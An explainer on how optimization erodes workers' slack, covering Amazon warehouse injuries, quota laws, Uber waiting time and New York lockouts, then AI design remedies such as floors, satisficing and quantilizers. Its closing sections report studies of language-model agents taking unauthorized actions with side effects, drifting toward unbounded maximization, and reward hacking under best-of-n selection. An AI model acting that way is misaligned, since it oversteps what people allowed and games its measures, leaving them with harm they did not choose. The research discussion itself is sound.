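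An average of this kind allows pauses, so it may look flexible to a designer, but even a tired worker has to work faster to make up for them. At 13 seconds per item, he has to scan 277 items an hour. If he spends five minutes going to the bathroom, he has to scan an item every 11.9 seconds for the other 55 minutes to catch up. If he always works at 12 seconds per item, he has about four and a half free minutes an hour, and at 11 seconds he has about nine.

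### Injuries

Speed matters because working faster may injure people. The committee compared recordable injuries, which are mainly those that lead to lost or restricted work or need more than first aid. In 2023, Amazon's warehouses recorded 6.54 per 100 full-time workers, while the industry average was 4.8. Amazon is large enough to raise that average, so the committee's staff also calculated the rate for all other warehouses. Amazon's rate was nearly double theirs in every year from 2017 to 2023.

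Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees, which averaged 5.4 injuries. The committee objects that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses are that large, and that those 168 employ nearly 80 percent of all workers in the category, so the average mostly reflects Amazon's own warehouses. The objection is fair, but the figures are hard to reconcile. If Amazon's large warehouses had the company's overall rate, other companies' large warehouses would need a rate below 1 to bring the average down to 5.4. Either Amazon's large sites are safer than its small ones, or the two government data sets behind these figures don't match well.

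Amazon also points out that its injury rate fell by about 30 percent between 2019 and 2023. The committee accepts this but notes that 2019 was an unusually bad year. The committee's figures show a fall of only about 10 percent since 2017.

None of these comparisons can separate speed from other causes, such as heavier goods or less experienced staff. The committee's more direct evidence comes from Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study begun in 2020 that examined two pandemic policies, more time off and a pause in discipline for workers who missed speed requirements. It found that both lowered the risk of injury. Consistent with this, the company-wide injury rate fell from 9.01 in 2019 to 6.59 in 2020 and rose to 7.64 in 2021, although the pandemic changed much else in warehouses. The Soteria team asked Amazon to adopt the policies formally, but senior leaders refused, citing productivity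 and on-time delivery.

A second Amazon team audited Soteria's findings and proposed that injuries came from workers' "frailty" instead. Amazon told the committee that this second analysis was the accurate one. Frailty could explain why one worker gets hurt while another working at the same speed does not. It explains less well why risk fell when Amazon relaxed its discipline, unless the workforce changed at the same time, which is possible because Amazon hired heavily in 2020.

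Another internal study, Project Elderwand, estimated in 2021 how many times per shift a worker who picks items from storage could repeat the same movements before the risk of back injury rose. Amazon tested how a limit would affect customers, then decided against one. According to the committee, the company continued to use very short breaks that had been found to have no effect on musculoskeletal disorders, such as muscle and joint injuries. This suggests that not all slack protects health, perhaps because a brief pause does little for a worker's back if she still has to complete the same number of movements by the end of the shift.

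In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, a study of robots at Amazon, Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran found that fulfillment centers with robots had about 40 percent fewer severe injuries than those without, but 77 percent more minor ones. The robots bring shelves to the workers, which spares them long walks and some dangerous work but leaves them repeating a few movements at one station. A designer would reasonably want to remove the walking as friction, but it probably also gave the workers' arms a rest that nobody had accounted for.

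Amazon rejected the Senate report as selective and outdated, noting that in Washington State a judge and then an appeals board had thrown out citations alleging a hazardous pace of work. The report came from the majority staff of a committee whose chairman had long criticized Amazon. The staff relied heavily on interviews with 135 workers, who may have had worse experiences than most. They relied on interviews partly because Amazon had supplied only 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff.

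Also in December 2024, Amazon settled federal cases about strain injuries at ten of its sites. It agreed to pay a $145,000 penalty and take company-wide measures to reduce such injuries. Amazon has since reported "meaningful, sustained improvement" and committed hundreds of millions of dollars to safety in 2026.

This evidence is about speed requirements and doesn't show that Full Facility Load Balancing injures anyone. The tool might prevent injuries by sending help to overloaded stations, but it might also cause them by filling the lulls in which people recover or by moving workers to jobs they seldom do. Amazon could learn which effect is larger by tracking injuries at its pilot sites, if the pilots last long enough.

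### Quota laws

Several states have limited the quotas that warehouse employers may set. California's AB 701, which took effect in January 2022, applies to companies with at least 100 employees at one warehouse or 1,000 across several in the state. They must give each worker a written description of any quota and the penalty for missing it. They may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the bathroom (including the time to walk there and back) or following safety law. Workers can also request records of their own speed. New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act, signed in December 2022, likewise protects workers from undisclosed or unlawful quotas, according to The Verge's *New NY state law takes aim at warehouse work quotas* (2022).

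The rule on breaks and bathrooms sets a minimum, and the theorem on omitted goods predicts that an optimizer will provide only that minimum. Another part of California's AB 701 changes the proxy itself by requiring employers' tracking systems to count time spent following safety rules as productive time. This includes time spent on steps such as using a ladder properly, which workers told the Senate committee they skipped because these slowed them down.

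Neither law protects time to share a joke or eat a piece of fruit. Both apply only to quotas, meaning required speeds or amounts of work with a penalty for falling short. Software that moves a worker whenever work slows at her station doesn't set her speed, so it could probably remove most of her pauses without violating either law.

Companies can also dispute what counts as a quota. In June 2024, California's labor commissioner announced fines of nearly $6 million against Amazon for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon planned to appeal. It said that it evaluates people over a long period relative to their whole site's performance, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Fined Nearly $6M over Warehouse Quotas in California*. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fights States on Defining Quotas in Warehouse Safety Laws* reports that the commissioner, when announcing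 the fines, said that comparing workers with one another was exactly what the law was written to prevent. An employers' lawyer told Bloomberg Law that some performance expectations may well not qualify as quotas.

The commissioner's concern makes sense if workers need to know how much slack they have. A worker with a fixed target of 250 items an hour can reach it and slow down, but one whose target depends on how fast her colleagues work can't know when she has done enough. If everyone speeds up by 10%, the same people remain at the bottom of the ranking and everyone has less time to spare.

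The fines are small for a company the size of Amazon. Nearly $6 million is less than an hour and a half of its 2023 profit, and federal regulators proposed less than $300,000 in total for more than 50 safety violations over two years. A firm that weighs these fines against labor savings would have little reason to change. Disclosure may matter more, because workers and unions can use a written quota as evidence.

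Some states have since gone beyond quotas and regulated warehouse ergonomics. Minnesota and Washington did so in 2023, and New York followed with its Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act in December 2024, according to *Movement to Hold Amazon Accountable for Harms to Warehouse Workers Gains Momentum*, by the worker-advocacy group NELP. These rules address repetitive strain itself, which Elderwand's results suggest is a better way to prevent back injuries than adding very short breaks.

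It is unclear whether the quota laws have reduced injuries. Amazon's national injury rate fell from 7.64 in 2021 to 6.54 in 2023, as the laws in California and New York took effect, but that rate includes many states without such laws. The average for all large warehouses also fell, from 6.7 to 5.4. A better test would compare Amazon's warehouses in states with and without a quota law, before and after each law took effect. Federal regulators publish injury records for individual warehouses, so researchers already have much of the data for this comparison.

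## Waiting time in ride-hailing and delivery work

Amazon pays its warehouse workers by the hour, so it can save money when software finds a task for an idle person. Uber, Lyft and most delivery apps pay by the job, so a driver waiting for the next one costs them very little. Software that minimizes a ride-hailing company's costs is therefore unlikely to remove much idle time. It may even add idle time, because riders get a car quickly only if some drivers are free, and the drivers bear the cost of waiting.

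Like the pharmacist's customers, riders wait much longer when nearly all capacity is in use. Ride-hailing needs extra slack because a free driver must also be nearby. If idle drivers wait at random points, the distance to the nearest one shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving the pickup time takes four times as many idle drivers.

In an invented city, riders request 1,500 trips an hour, and the average pickup takes 40/√n minutes, where n is the number of idle drivers. Each minute of waiting costs the platform 20 cents per request in lost bookings. If an idle driver costs the platform w dollars an hour, its total hourly cost is

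12,000/√n + wn,

which is lowest when n = (6,000/w)^(2/3).

- If the platform pays idle drivers $20 an hour, the best number is about 45, and riders wait six minutes.
- If it pays them nothing, and each costs it only $1 an hour in overheads, the best number is about 330, and riders wait just over two minutes.

The 285 additional drivers save the platform about $1,130 an hour in bookings. If their time is worth $20 an hour, they give up $5,700 an hour to do so. The optimizer's objective doesn't include that $5,700, so it hasn't made a mistake by that measure.

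Drivers can leave, which limits how far this goes, though the limit works slowly for drivers who have bought a car for the job. Suppose drivers earn $40 for each hour with a passenger and could earn $20 an hour elsewhere. New drivers will keep joining until everyone is busy only half the time. If the platform raises the $40 rate to $50, more people will join until drivers are busy 40 percent of the time and earn $20 an hour again. When anyone can join, higher pay per trip may lead to longer waits without raising hourly earnings.

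### Uber drivers' own records

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) measured waiting time from the records of 258 British Uber drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The drivers obtained these records through their legal right to copies of their data, with help from Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers.

The researchers compared the years before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which began in London in February 2023. Uber previously based fares on time and distance and kept a fixed share, most recently 25 percent. Under dynamic pricing, it sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

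Drivers' hourly pay depends on which hours count as work. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Uber drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available for a trip. Uber still pays them only for driving to a pickup and carrying the passenger.

| Average pay per hour, adjusted for inflation | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
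| With waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough estimate of the share of working time that Uber paid for, which fell from 60 percent to 53 percent. On this estimate, longer waits account for about four fifths of the fall in hourly pay. Most of the fall therefore doesn't appear in pay figures based on Uber's definition of working time. Neither row deducts fuel, insurance or maintenance.

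Binns and colleagues also found that in most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting than carrying passengers. They write that waiting rose by just over an hour a week, which looks too small. At the estimated shares, a driver with 30 paid hours a week would have waited over six hours more, working more than 56 hours instead of 50. Their graph shows hours per day, so they may have written "week" where they meant "day".

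Evidence from the pandemic also suggests that drivers provide the buffer. Around 2020, hourly pay varied much more when the researchers counted waiting time than when they didn't, because drivers spent more unpaid hours waiting when demand fell.

Uber has responded to complaints about its share of fares by saying that its weekly average has been stable for many years. In the data, the mean did stay at 25 percent, but the median rose to 29 percent, and Uber took a larger share of the fare on more expensive trips. The revenue it kept per driver for each hour on a trip rose by 38 percent between the period from 2020 to early 2022 and the period after dynamic pricing began. Of 114 drivers who worked throughout the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards.

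The researchers acknowledge that their study can't show that dynamic pricing caused any of the changes in pay or waiting. Passenger demand and the number of drivers were also changing, and people who volunteer data to a campaigning organization may have had worse experiences than most of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers. Some of the drivers blamed recruitment for the longer waits. Each new driver shortens riders' waits at almost no cost to Uber ("They have no cost, but we have cost", one driver said of the company), so recruitment seems at least as likely a cause as dynamic pricing.

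Binns and colleagues suggest that a platform could predict demand well enough to offer drivers set hours, which would reduce their waiting time. Better scheduling would replace some of the slack, as in the operating rooms.

### What drivers gain from choosing their hours

Set hours would also take away the freedom to choose when to work, which drivers value. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2017) estimates how Uber drivers' reservation wages, the lowest pay for which they will work, vary from hour to hour. Any pay above the reservation wage is the driver's surplus.

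Suppose a driver can earn $20 an hour. For four hours of the day, her reservation wage (the lowest wage she would accept) is $10 an hour. For another four it is $30, because she has to look after her children. If she chooses her hours, she works the first four and gains a surplus of $40. An eight-hour shift would give her the same $40 in the first half but cost her $40 in the second, so she would have no reason to take it.

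Chen and colleagues found in a 2019 study in the *Journal of Political Economy* that drivers gained more than twice as much surplus from the flexible arrangement as they would from less flexible ones. If drivers had to work inflexible hours at the same wages, they would cut the hours they offered by more than two thirds. Uber supplied the data through Emily Oehlsen, one of the four authors. Under its agreement with them, Uber could check how the paper presented confidential information but could not dispute the results.

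This is good evidence for the platforms' main argument, that their workers want flexibility, and it doesn't conflict with the British findings. The freedom to log off is slack in Mowshowitz's sense, but waiting with the app open mostly isn't, because the driver has to stay near her car and may have to leave within seconds. Chen and colleagues compared flexible hours with rigid ones and didn't examine whether waiting should be paid. Drivers could in principle choose their hours and also be paid for waiting.

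Requiring platforms to pay drivers for waiting time may threaten drivers' freedom to log in whenever they want. A platform that lets anyone log in at any time doesn't control how many idle drivers it has, so if it has to pay them, it has a reason to restrict who can log in.

### New York's minimum pay formula

Since February 2019, New York City has required ride-hailing companies to pay drivers indirectly for waiting time. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) sets out the method. The city divides the basic pay for a trip by the utilization rate, which is the time all drivers spend with passengers divided by the time they are logged in. If drivers log two million hours in total and carry passengers for one million, utilization is 50 percent, so a trip with basic pay of $20 pays $40. Half of that covers the time between trips.

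Since August 2025, the formula has used separate utilization rates for distance and time:

minimum pay = (miles × mileage rate)/distance utilization + (minutes × time rate)/time utilization.

Distance utilization is the share of miles that drivers travel with a passenger. The city sets it at 68.5 percent and time utilization at 53.3 percent. According to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Industry Notice #26-03* (2026), the rates since March 2026 for a car without wheelchair access are $1.283 a mile and 68.1 cents a minute. These are the basic rates divided by distance and time utilization respectively, so the basic rates are about 87.9 cents a mile and 36.3 cents a minute.

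The table applies them to a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes. The second column uses 58 percent, the time utilization rate that the city applied before the change, and keeps the distance rate the same.

| | Time utilization 53.3% | Time utilization 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for distance | $9.62 | $9.62 |
| Pay for time | $20.43 | $18.78 |
| Minimum pay for the trip | $30.05 | $28.40 |

A company that kept its drivers busier would save $1.65 on this trip. The drivers would lose nothing, because they would complete more trips in an hour. As long as the utilization rate in the formula matches actual utilization, the time part of their pay is $21.78 per logged-in hour (60 × 36.3 cents), however long they wait. Under the formula, the companies therefore pay for idle time, which they have the most control over.

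### How the companies responded

The economists who evaluated the formula in 2018 expected companies to raise utilization mainly by taking on fewer new drivers. Companies could also assign a driver's next trip before the current one ended, or encourage shared rides. According to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission, the companies kept adding drivers anyway, and shared rides fell by about 95 percent.

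Two details of the rule probably weakened companies' incentive to keep drivers busy. First, the city calculated one utilization rate for the whole industry, so if Uber signed up too many drivers, Lyft paid part of the cost. Second, under the version in force until 2025, the city applied a rate of 58 percent if actual utilization in the previous year was at least 53 percent, and the actual rate if it was lower. A fall from 53 to 52.9 percent would have raised minimum pay by almost 10 percent for a year, but above the threshold, companies gained nothing from keeping drivers busier, and drivers received less than full pay for their waiting time.

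In 2019 and again in 2024, companies raised utilization by locking drivers out of the apps. Bloomberg News' *Uber is locking out NYC drivers mid-shift to lower minimum pay* (2024) reported that Uber had begun the lockouts in May, when demand was low, and that Lyft was threatening to follow. Some drivers said their earnings had fallen by as much as half. Both companies blamed the rule that made them pay for idle time.

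Uber and Lyft said that they rarely locked drivers out of their apps. Bloomberg then collected screenshots from nearly 900 drivers over WhatsApp, according to *Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies' Labor Lockouts* by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The Online Journalism Awards' *Crowdsourcing Rideshare Driver Lockouts* credits the investigation with proving that lockouts weren't rare. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes Bloomberg's description of a driver called Mohamed, whom Uber locked out for three of the five hours he was on the road and Lyft locked out for all five. Documented's *Uber Still Locks Drivers Out Of The App Despite NYC Deal* (2024) reported that lockouts continued after Uber made a deal with New York City.

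The companies had a point, because a regulator that charges them for idle drivers should expect them to keep fewer of them, and the city did want higher utilization. Limiting recruitment would also have kept people from working, though mostly people who hadn't yet rented or bought a car.

But a lockout can remove idle time from the record without ending it. Suppose Mohamed had a passenger for one of the two hours when he could use Uber. Uber would record his utilization as 50 percent, although he carried passengers for only 20 percent of his time on the road. Utilization had been a reasonable proxy for how well a company used its drivers' time, but a company can raise it by counting fewer hours as well as by providing more trips. Locked-out drivers still waited, but they were no longer paid for it and didn't know when they could start again. The New York City Comptroller (2024) put the potential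 loss to drivers at hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The rules of 2025

In June 2025, the Commission adopted rules that restricted lockouts and reduced the incentive for them. It based the new utilization rates on data from May 2023 to April 2024, the latest 12 months without lockouts. It also stopped adjusting the rates automatically, so any change now requires a new rule and public comment.

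Companies must give a driver 72 hours' notice before restricting her access to the app on a given day. Once they let her start, they must keep it open to her for 16 hours, with exceptions for misconduct, excessive refusals and safety limits on driving time. The fine is $500 for each violation.

Uber and Lyft objected that the access rules interfered with how they ran their businesses. Lyft also argued that higher minimum pay would raise fares, reduce demand and leave drivers with less work. It said it might have to remove some drivers from the platform. The Commission replied that it had heard such warnings for almost seven years without seeing enough evidence for them.

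Under fixed rates, a lockout no longer affects what a company pays per trip, at least until the city revises the rates. But companies also no longer pay more per trip when they add idle drivers, so the rates compensate drivers for an average amount of waiting without discouraging more of it. If the companies added drivers until actual time utilization fell to 48 percent, they would still pay 68.1 cents a minute, and the time part of a driver's pay would drop from $21.78 an hour to $19.61. The city's limit on new vehicle licenses restrains recruitment somewhat, and the Commission can revise the rates if utilization falls.

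Charging each company for every minute its own drivers are logged in would restore the incentive, and neither company could pass the cost of its idle drivers to the other. The charge would also give both companies a stronger reason to lock drivers out, so the city would still need to guarantee drivers a minimum level of access.

The notice requirement protects slack more directly than the pay formula does. A company can still lock a driver out for a whole day, but if she learns on Monday that she can't work on Thursday, she can make other plans. During an unannounced lockout she is just as idle, but she can do little with the time because the lockout could end at any moment.

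The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2026) reports that drivers' median gross earnings ranged from about $1,100 to $1,400 a week between February 2025 and January 2026. This was in line with previous years, apart from a small rise after the pay changes. These early figures don't include hours worked, so they don't show whether drivers now wait less.

New York City also has a minimum pay standard for app delivery workers, and its experience has been similar. *'Really Precarious'* (Lebowitz, 2026) describes a city report that found the standard had raised wages but left the work unsafe and unstable. Workers could still lose access to their accounts. *Lawless Delivery App Motoclick 'Subverting' Minimum Pay* (Lebowitz, 2026) reports that delivery companies and intermediaries were getting around the standard. A price on waiting has little effect if a company can send the work through another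 firm that doesn't pay that price.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union has taken a different approach, which concerns the software and the worker's legal status more than the price of waiting. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, explain the main requirements of its 2024 Platform Work Directive. The law presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. It also sets several conditions for automated management:

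- Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance.
- Only a human being may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker.
- Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, and must give workers a private channel to communicate with one another.

Workers also have a right to human review of significant decisions and can contest those that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Platforms are not allowed to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state.

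These rules could expose systems that penalize workers for taking time off. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo had unlawfully reduced riders' access to later shifts when they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings.

None of these conditions requires a platform to pay for waiting. Employment status could do so indirectly, because employees are usually entitled to a minimum wage for their working time, but only if national law counts waiting as work. Even a favorable ruling may not be enough. In Britain, which is outside the EU, Uber's drivers won a ruling in 2021 that waiting counts as work, but they still receive no separate pay for standby time.

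Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

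Simet and Bacciarelli report that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline. In Germany, the chamber that represents the states had urged the government to produce one. It also suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their workers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support this requirement in *Employees without Employers* as a way to stop platforms from using subcontractors. Poland had a draft by early November. Kowalik (2026) writes in *Polska zmaga się z unijną dyrektywą o pracy platformowej* that it came after many months of waiting.

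The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for passing a whistle-blower law late. Meanwhile, platform workers in most member states depend on older laws, but breaking these can still be costly for companies. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

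## Ways to write slack into an AI system's goals and limits

Break rules and pay formulas bind a company, which then decides what its software may do. A designer can also write similar rules into the software. In the 480-minute shift, the true value V was 7.09 with 96 minutes of slack, the best amount, and 6.57 with 5 minutes.

### Floors

The simplest remedy is a floor on slack. The scheduler still maximizes work, but only among schedules with at least a set minimum of slack, so it chooses exactly that minimum. A floor of 60 minutes gives a V of 7.06, which recovers about 95 percent of what was lost in the shift with 5 minutes of slack. The designer doesn't need to know the formula for V to choose a good floor, because any floor between 40 and 175 minutes gives a V above 7.0.

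Floors fail when the scheduler can cut slack that they don't cover. Suppose workers have a 30-minute break and spend 450 minutes at their stations, pausing between items for a tenth of that time, which gives them 75 minutes of slack in total. The designer then requires 60 minutes of protected breaks, and the scheduler raises the required pace until the pauses between items disappear. This doubles the official breaks but cuts total slack to 60 minutes, and V falls from 7.08 to 7.06. The drop in V understates the harm because V is based on minutes and leaves out the strain of working faster.

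If the designer also fixes the pace, workers keep their pauses during the remaining 420 minutes, which brings total slack to 102 minutes and V to 7.09. A floor on breaks therefore works much better alongside a limit on pace.

A scheduler could also meet the floor with 60 one-minute pauses, or with time that workers spend waiting beside a stalled machine. The designer can rule these out by requiring a minimum length, advance notice, permission to leave the station, and some overlap between colleagues' breaks, but someone has to think of each condition.

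### Prices

The designer can instead include slack in the objective, but giving it a fixed weight works badly. Suppose the scheduler maximizes w + ps, where w is minutes of work, s is minutes of slack, and p is the weight on slack. Every minute moved from work to slack changes the score by the same amount, so the scheduler leaves no slack when p is 0.99 and cancels all the work when p is 1.01.

For the scheduler to give a sensible answer, each added minute of slack has to count for less than the one before. If the scheduler maximizes w + 96 ln(s), where w is minutes of work and s is minutes of slack, the next minute of slack counts for about 96/s minutes of work. That is 9.6 minutes when workers have 10 minutes of slack, and half a minute when they have 192. The scheduler stops adding slack at 96 minutes, where another minute of slack counts as much as a minute of work.

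Someone has to choose the figure of 96, but a moderate mistake does little damage, as with the weights in the earlier version of this example. Choosing 48 would still give a V of 7.04. The more serious problem is that assigning a value to slack lets the scheduler trade it for work. Suppose that in a busy week the company counts each minute of work as k minutes. The scheduler then leaves 96/k minutes of slack, which is 24 when k is 4 and about 5 when k is 20. Some reduction may be reasonable if customers badly need the goods, but the company sets k and the workers lose the slack. Adding a 60-minute minimum would keep the scheduler from cutting slack any further than that.

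A price also rewards every minute that the system records as slack, which creates an incentive to record waiting as free time. A 60-minute floor creates the same incentive, but only until the records show 60 minutes. New York's pay formula gave companies the opposite incentive, to lock drivers out so that their waiting went unrecorded.

### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon used the word satisficing for aiming for a good-enough result, called the aspiration level, instead of the best one. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes the standard rule. An agent chooses options at random until it finds one whose average reward is above its aspiration level, then keeps choosing that option.

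Suppose the scheduler only has to schedule at least 384 minutes of work. Any schedule with up to 96 minutes of slack is then acceptable, so the outcome depends on where the search begins. If it begins with an existing schedule that has 96 minutes of slack, the scheduler changes nothing, but if it begins with the busiest schedule, workers get no slack. If the scheduler picks an acceptable schedule at random, slack averages 48 minutes, but about one shift in ten has less than 10 minutes. The average V is 6.96, no better than a 30-minute floor would achieve.

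The aspiration level can also be too high. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows, for one model of satisficing, that exploration then never settles. A scheduler told to find 500 minutes of work in a 480-minute shift might keep reshuffling the roster, making any remaining free time hard to use. The paper also notes that animals tend to prefer variable food sources when they expect to fall short of what they need. A scheduler that is behind its target might likewise take risks, such as giving up its reserve for breakdowns. Adjusting the level to what the system observes could help, unless each good week raises the next week's target.

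Uncertainty can turn a satisficer back into a maximizer. If machines sometimes break down and the designer rewards the scheduler for the probability of completing 384 minutes of work, each extra minute of planned work raises that probability, so the scheduler plans for 480 minutes.

The agents in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) avoid this by aiming for an expected result inside a chosen set, which can have an upper limit as well as a lower one. They never combine their measures into a single score, so a designer could ask for 370 to 400 minutes of work and 80 to 110 minutes of slack. But the limits apply only to the expected result. An average of 96 minutes of slack could come from alternating days of 1 minute and 191 minutes, which would give an average V of only 6.58. These agents also use safety criteria to choose among acceptable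 plans, and the designer would need to make day-to-day variation one of those criteria.

### Satisficing in language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea to language models, using something close to a floor. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, while requiring the expected value of others, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold. At each step as the model writes, SITAlign takes the most likely next words or word fragments, estimates how each would affect the finished answer's scores, and favors those with the highest weighted total.

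A designer who sets a floor on a secondary score also sets a trade-off between that score and the main one, whether or not anyone calculates it. The weight on the secondary score measures how much the main score would gain if the designer lowered the floor slightly. In the shift example, raising the floor by one minute takes away one minute of work. If an answer clears the floor with room to spare, the weight is zero, as complementary slackness implies.

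The paper also shows a way to choose a threshold. The researchers generated 20 answers to each prompt in a test set, scored their harmlessness from −36 to 0, and had GPT-4 judge samples from each part of the range. Over 90 percent of the answers that scored −12 or higher were harmless, so −12 seemed a good enough threshold. With a threshold on harmlessness, SITAlign did 22.3 percent better than an existing method that combines all the goals, measured by how often GPT-4 judged its answers at least as helpful as the alternative. An employer could choose a floor for slack similarly by asking staff to rate shifts and finding the amount of slack above which nine in ten shifts are acceptable.

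Telling a language model to stop at a target may not be enough. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, 2025) tested language models on tasks with bounded or balanced targets and found that over long runs they drifted toward maximizing a single measure without limit. The paper concluded that this problem, familiar from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and reward, clearly still matters for language models. Newer models may do better, but a scheduler built on one should probably have a separate program that checks each roster against the floor.

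### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in a 2016 paper while she was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), explains the rule. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary practice, such as what a human manager would do. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

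Choosing only from the top fraction of the base distribution guarantees a limit on how far the results can depart from ordinary practice. If that fraction has total probability q, choosing only from it multiplies the probability of everything in it by 1/q. An outcome with probability P in the base distribution therefore has a new probability of at most P/q, which it reaches if all of P lies in the top fraction. With q at one tenth, nothing can become more than ten times as likely as before. Expected harm also can't exceed ten times its ordinary level, provided that no action has negative harm to offset the rest.

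In this invented workplace, managers ordinarily leave workers almost no rest in 2 percent of shifts:

| Slack (minutes) | Ordinary practice | Top half | Top tenth | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 4% | 20% | 100% |
| 30 | 8% | 16% | 80% | 0% |
| 60 | 40% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 96 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average V | 7.06 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.57 |

The quantilizer that draws from the top tenth does much less damage than the maximizer. But it reaches the 20 percent limit exactly, because the schedules with the least rest contain the most work, so they rank highest. Workers would have been better off with the managers' ordinary choices.

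Quantilizers limit harm but don't specifically protect slack. Their guarantee is most valuable against strange actions. If one manager in a million would lock the breakroom to keep people at their stations, a quantilizer drawing from the top tenth does so at most once in 100,000 shifts, and it never takes an action with zero probability in the base distribution. Shortening a break, however, is ordinary. *When to use quantilization* states the assumption behind the guarantee, which is that people may leave some failures out of an objective, but not the mistakes they often make themselves. This assumption fails when managers routinely cut breaks and their objective ignores slack. If they gave workers 5-minute breaks in a tenth of all shifts, the quantilizer would do so in every shift.

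Repetition weakens the guarantee further. Under ordinary practice, if each day is independent, the probability of five shifts in a row with almost no rest is about 3 in a billion. A quantilizer that draws anew each day raises this 100,000-fold, to about 3 in 10,000. A designer can avoid this by having it choose a whole week's roster at once, so that the factor of ten applies only once per week. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, or when the ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

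Quantilizers have one clear advantage over satisficers. A satisficer might hand its task to a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to reach a target, but a quantilizer is unlikely to do so if that move is very improbable under the base distribution. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also finds that quantilization makes systems more robust when their reward signal is sometimes wrong, though the strength of its guarantees depends heavily on the assumptions.

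A closely related method for language models, called best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. A larger n means harder optimization. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, the true quality of the chosen answer either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses direction exactly once. When quality rises and then falls, their HedgeTune algorithm finds where it peaks.

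Schedules can follow the same curve. Suppose past shifts had between 0 and 400 minutes of slack, with every amount equally common. The system draws n of these shifts at random and keeps the one with the most work. The average V is 6.78 for one draw, 6.95 for three, 6.86 for ten and 6.53 for 50. Three draws are about right, but the system can't learn that from the amount of work, which keeps rising with more draws. Somebody has to measure V, at least in a sample of shifts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats limits on drift from a trusted starting point as a central remedy for overoptimization, but adds that less optimization pressure doesn't repair an unreliable reward signal.

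### Side-effect penalties

AI agents often do things nobody asked for while pursuing a goal. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 percent of all runs, the agent took an unauthorized action with side effects, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. The rate was 12.8 percent even among runs that achieved the goal, and 38.8 percent in tasks with ambiguous instructions. These figures leave out most threats to slack because they exclude permitted actions, such as filling a colleague's free hour with an authorized meeting.

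Attainable utility preservation is a penalty meant to discourage side effects without a list of them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent some auxiliary goals in addition to its main task and penalize actions that change how well it could pursue them. In a given situation, the score of action a is

R(a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / ΣQᵢ(nothing).

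R(a) is the ordinary reward. Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal i from then on if it took action a, and Qᵢ(nothing) is the same quantity if it did nothing for a moment. The designer chooses λ, which loosely expresses how wrong R might be.

The auxiliary goals don't have to relate to what people want. In one of Turner and colleagues' small simulated worlds, an agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck for good. Five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to keep the agent from trapping the crate, because a stuck crate gets in the way of many different goals. But if λ is too large, the agent fails at its task. With λ above 1, it never completed the task in worlds where doing so ended the run.

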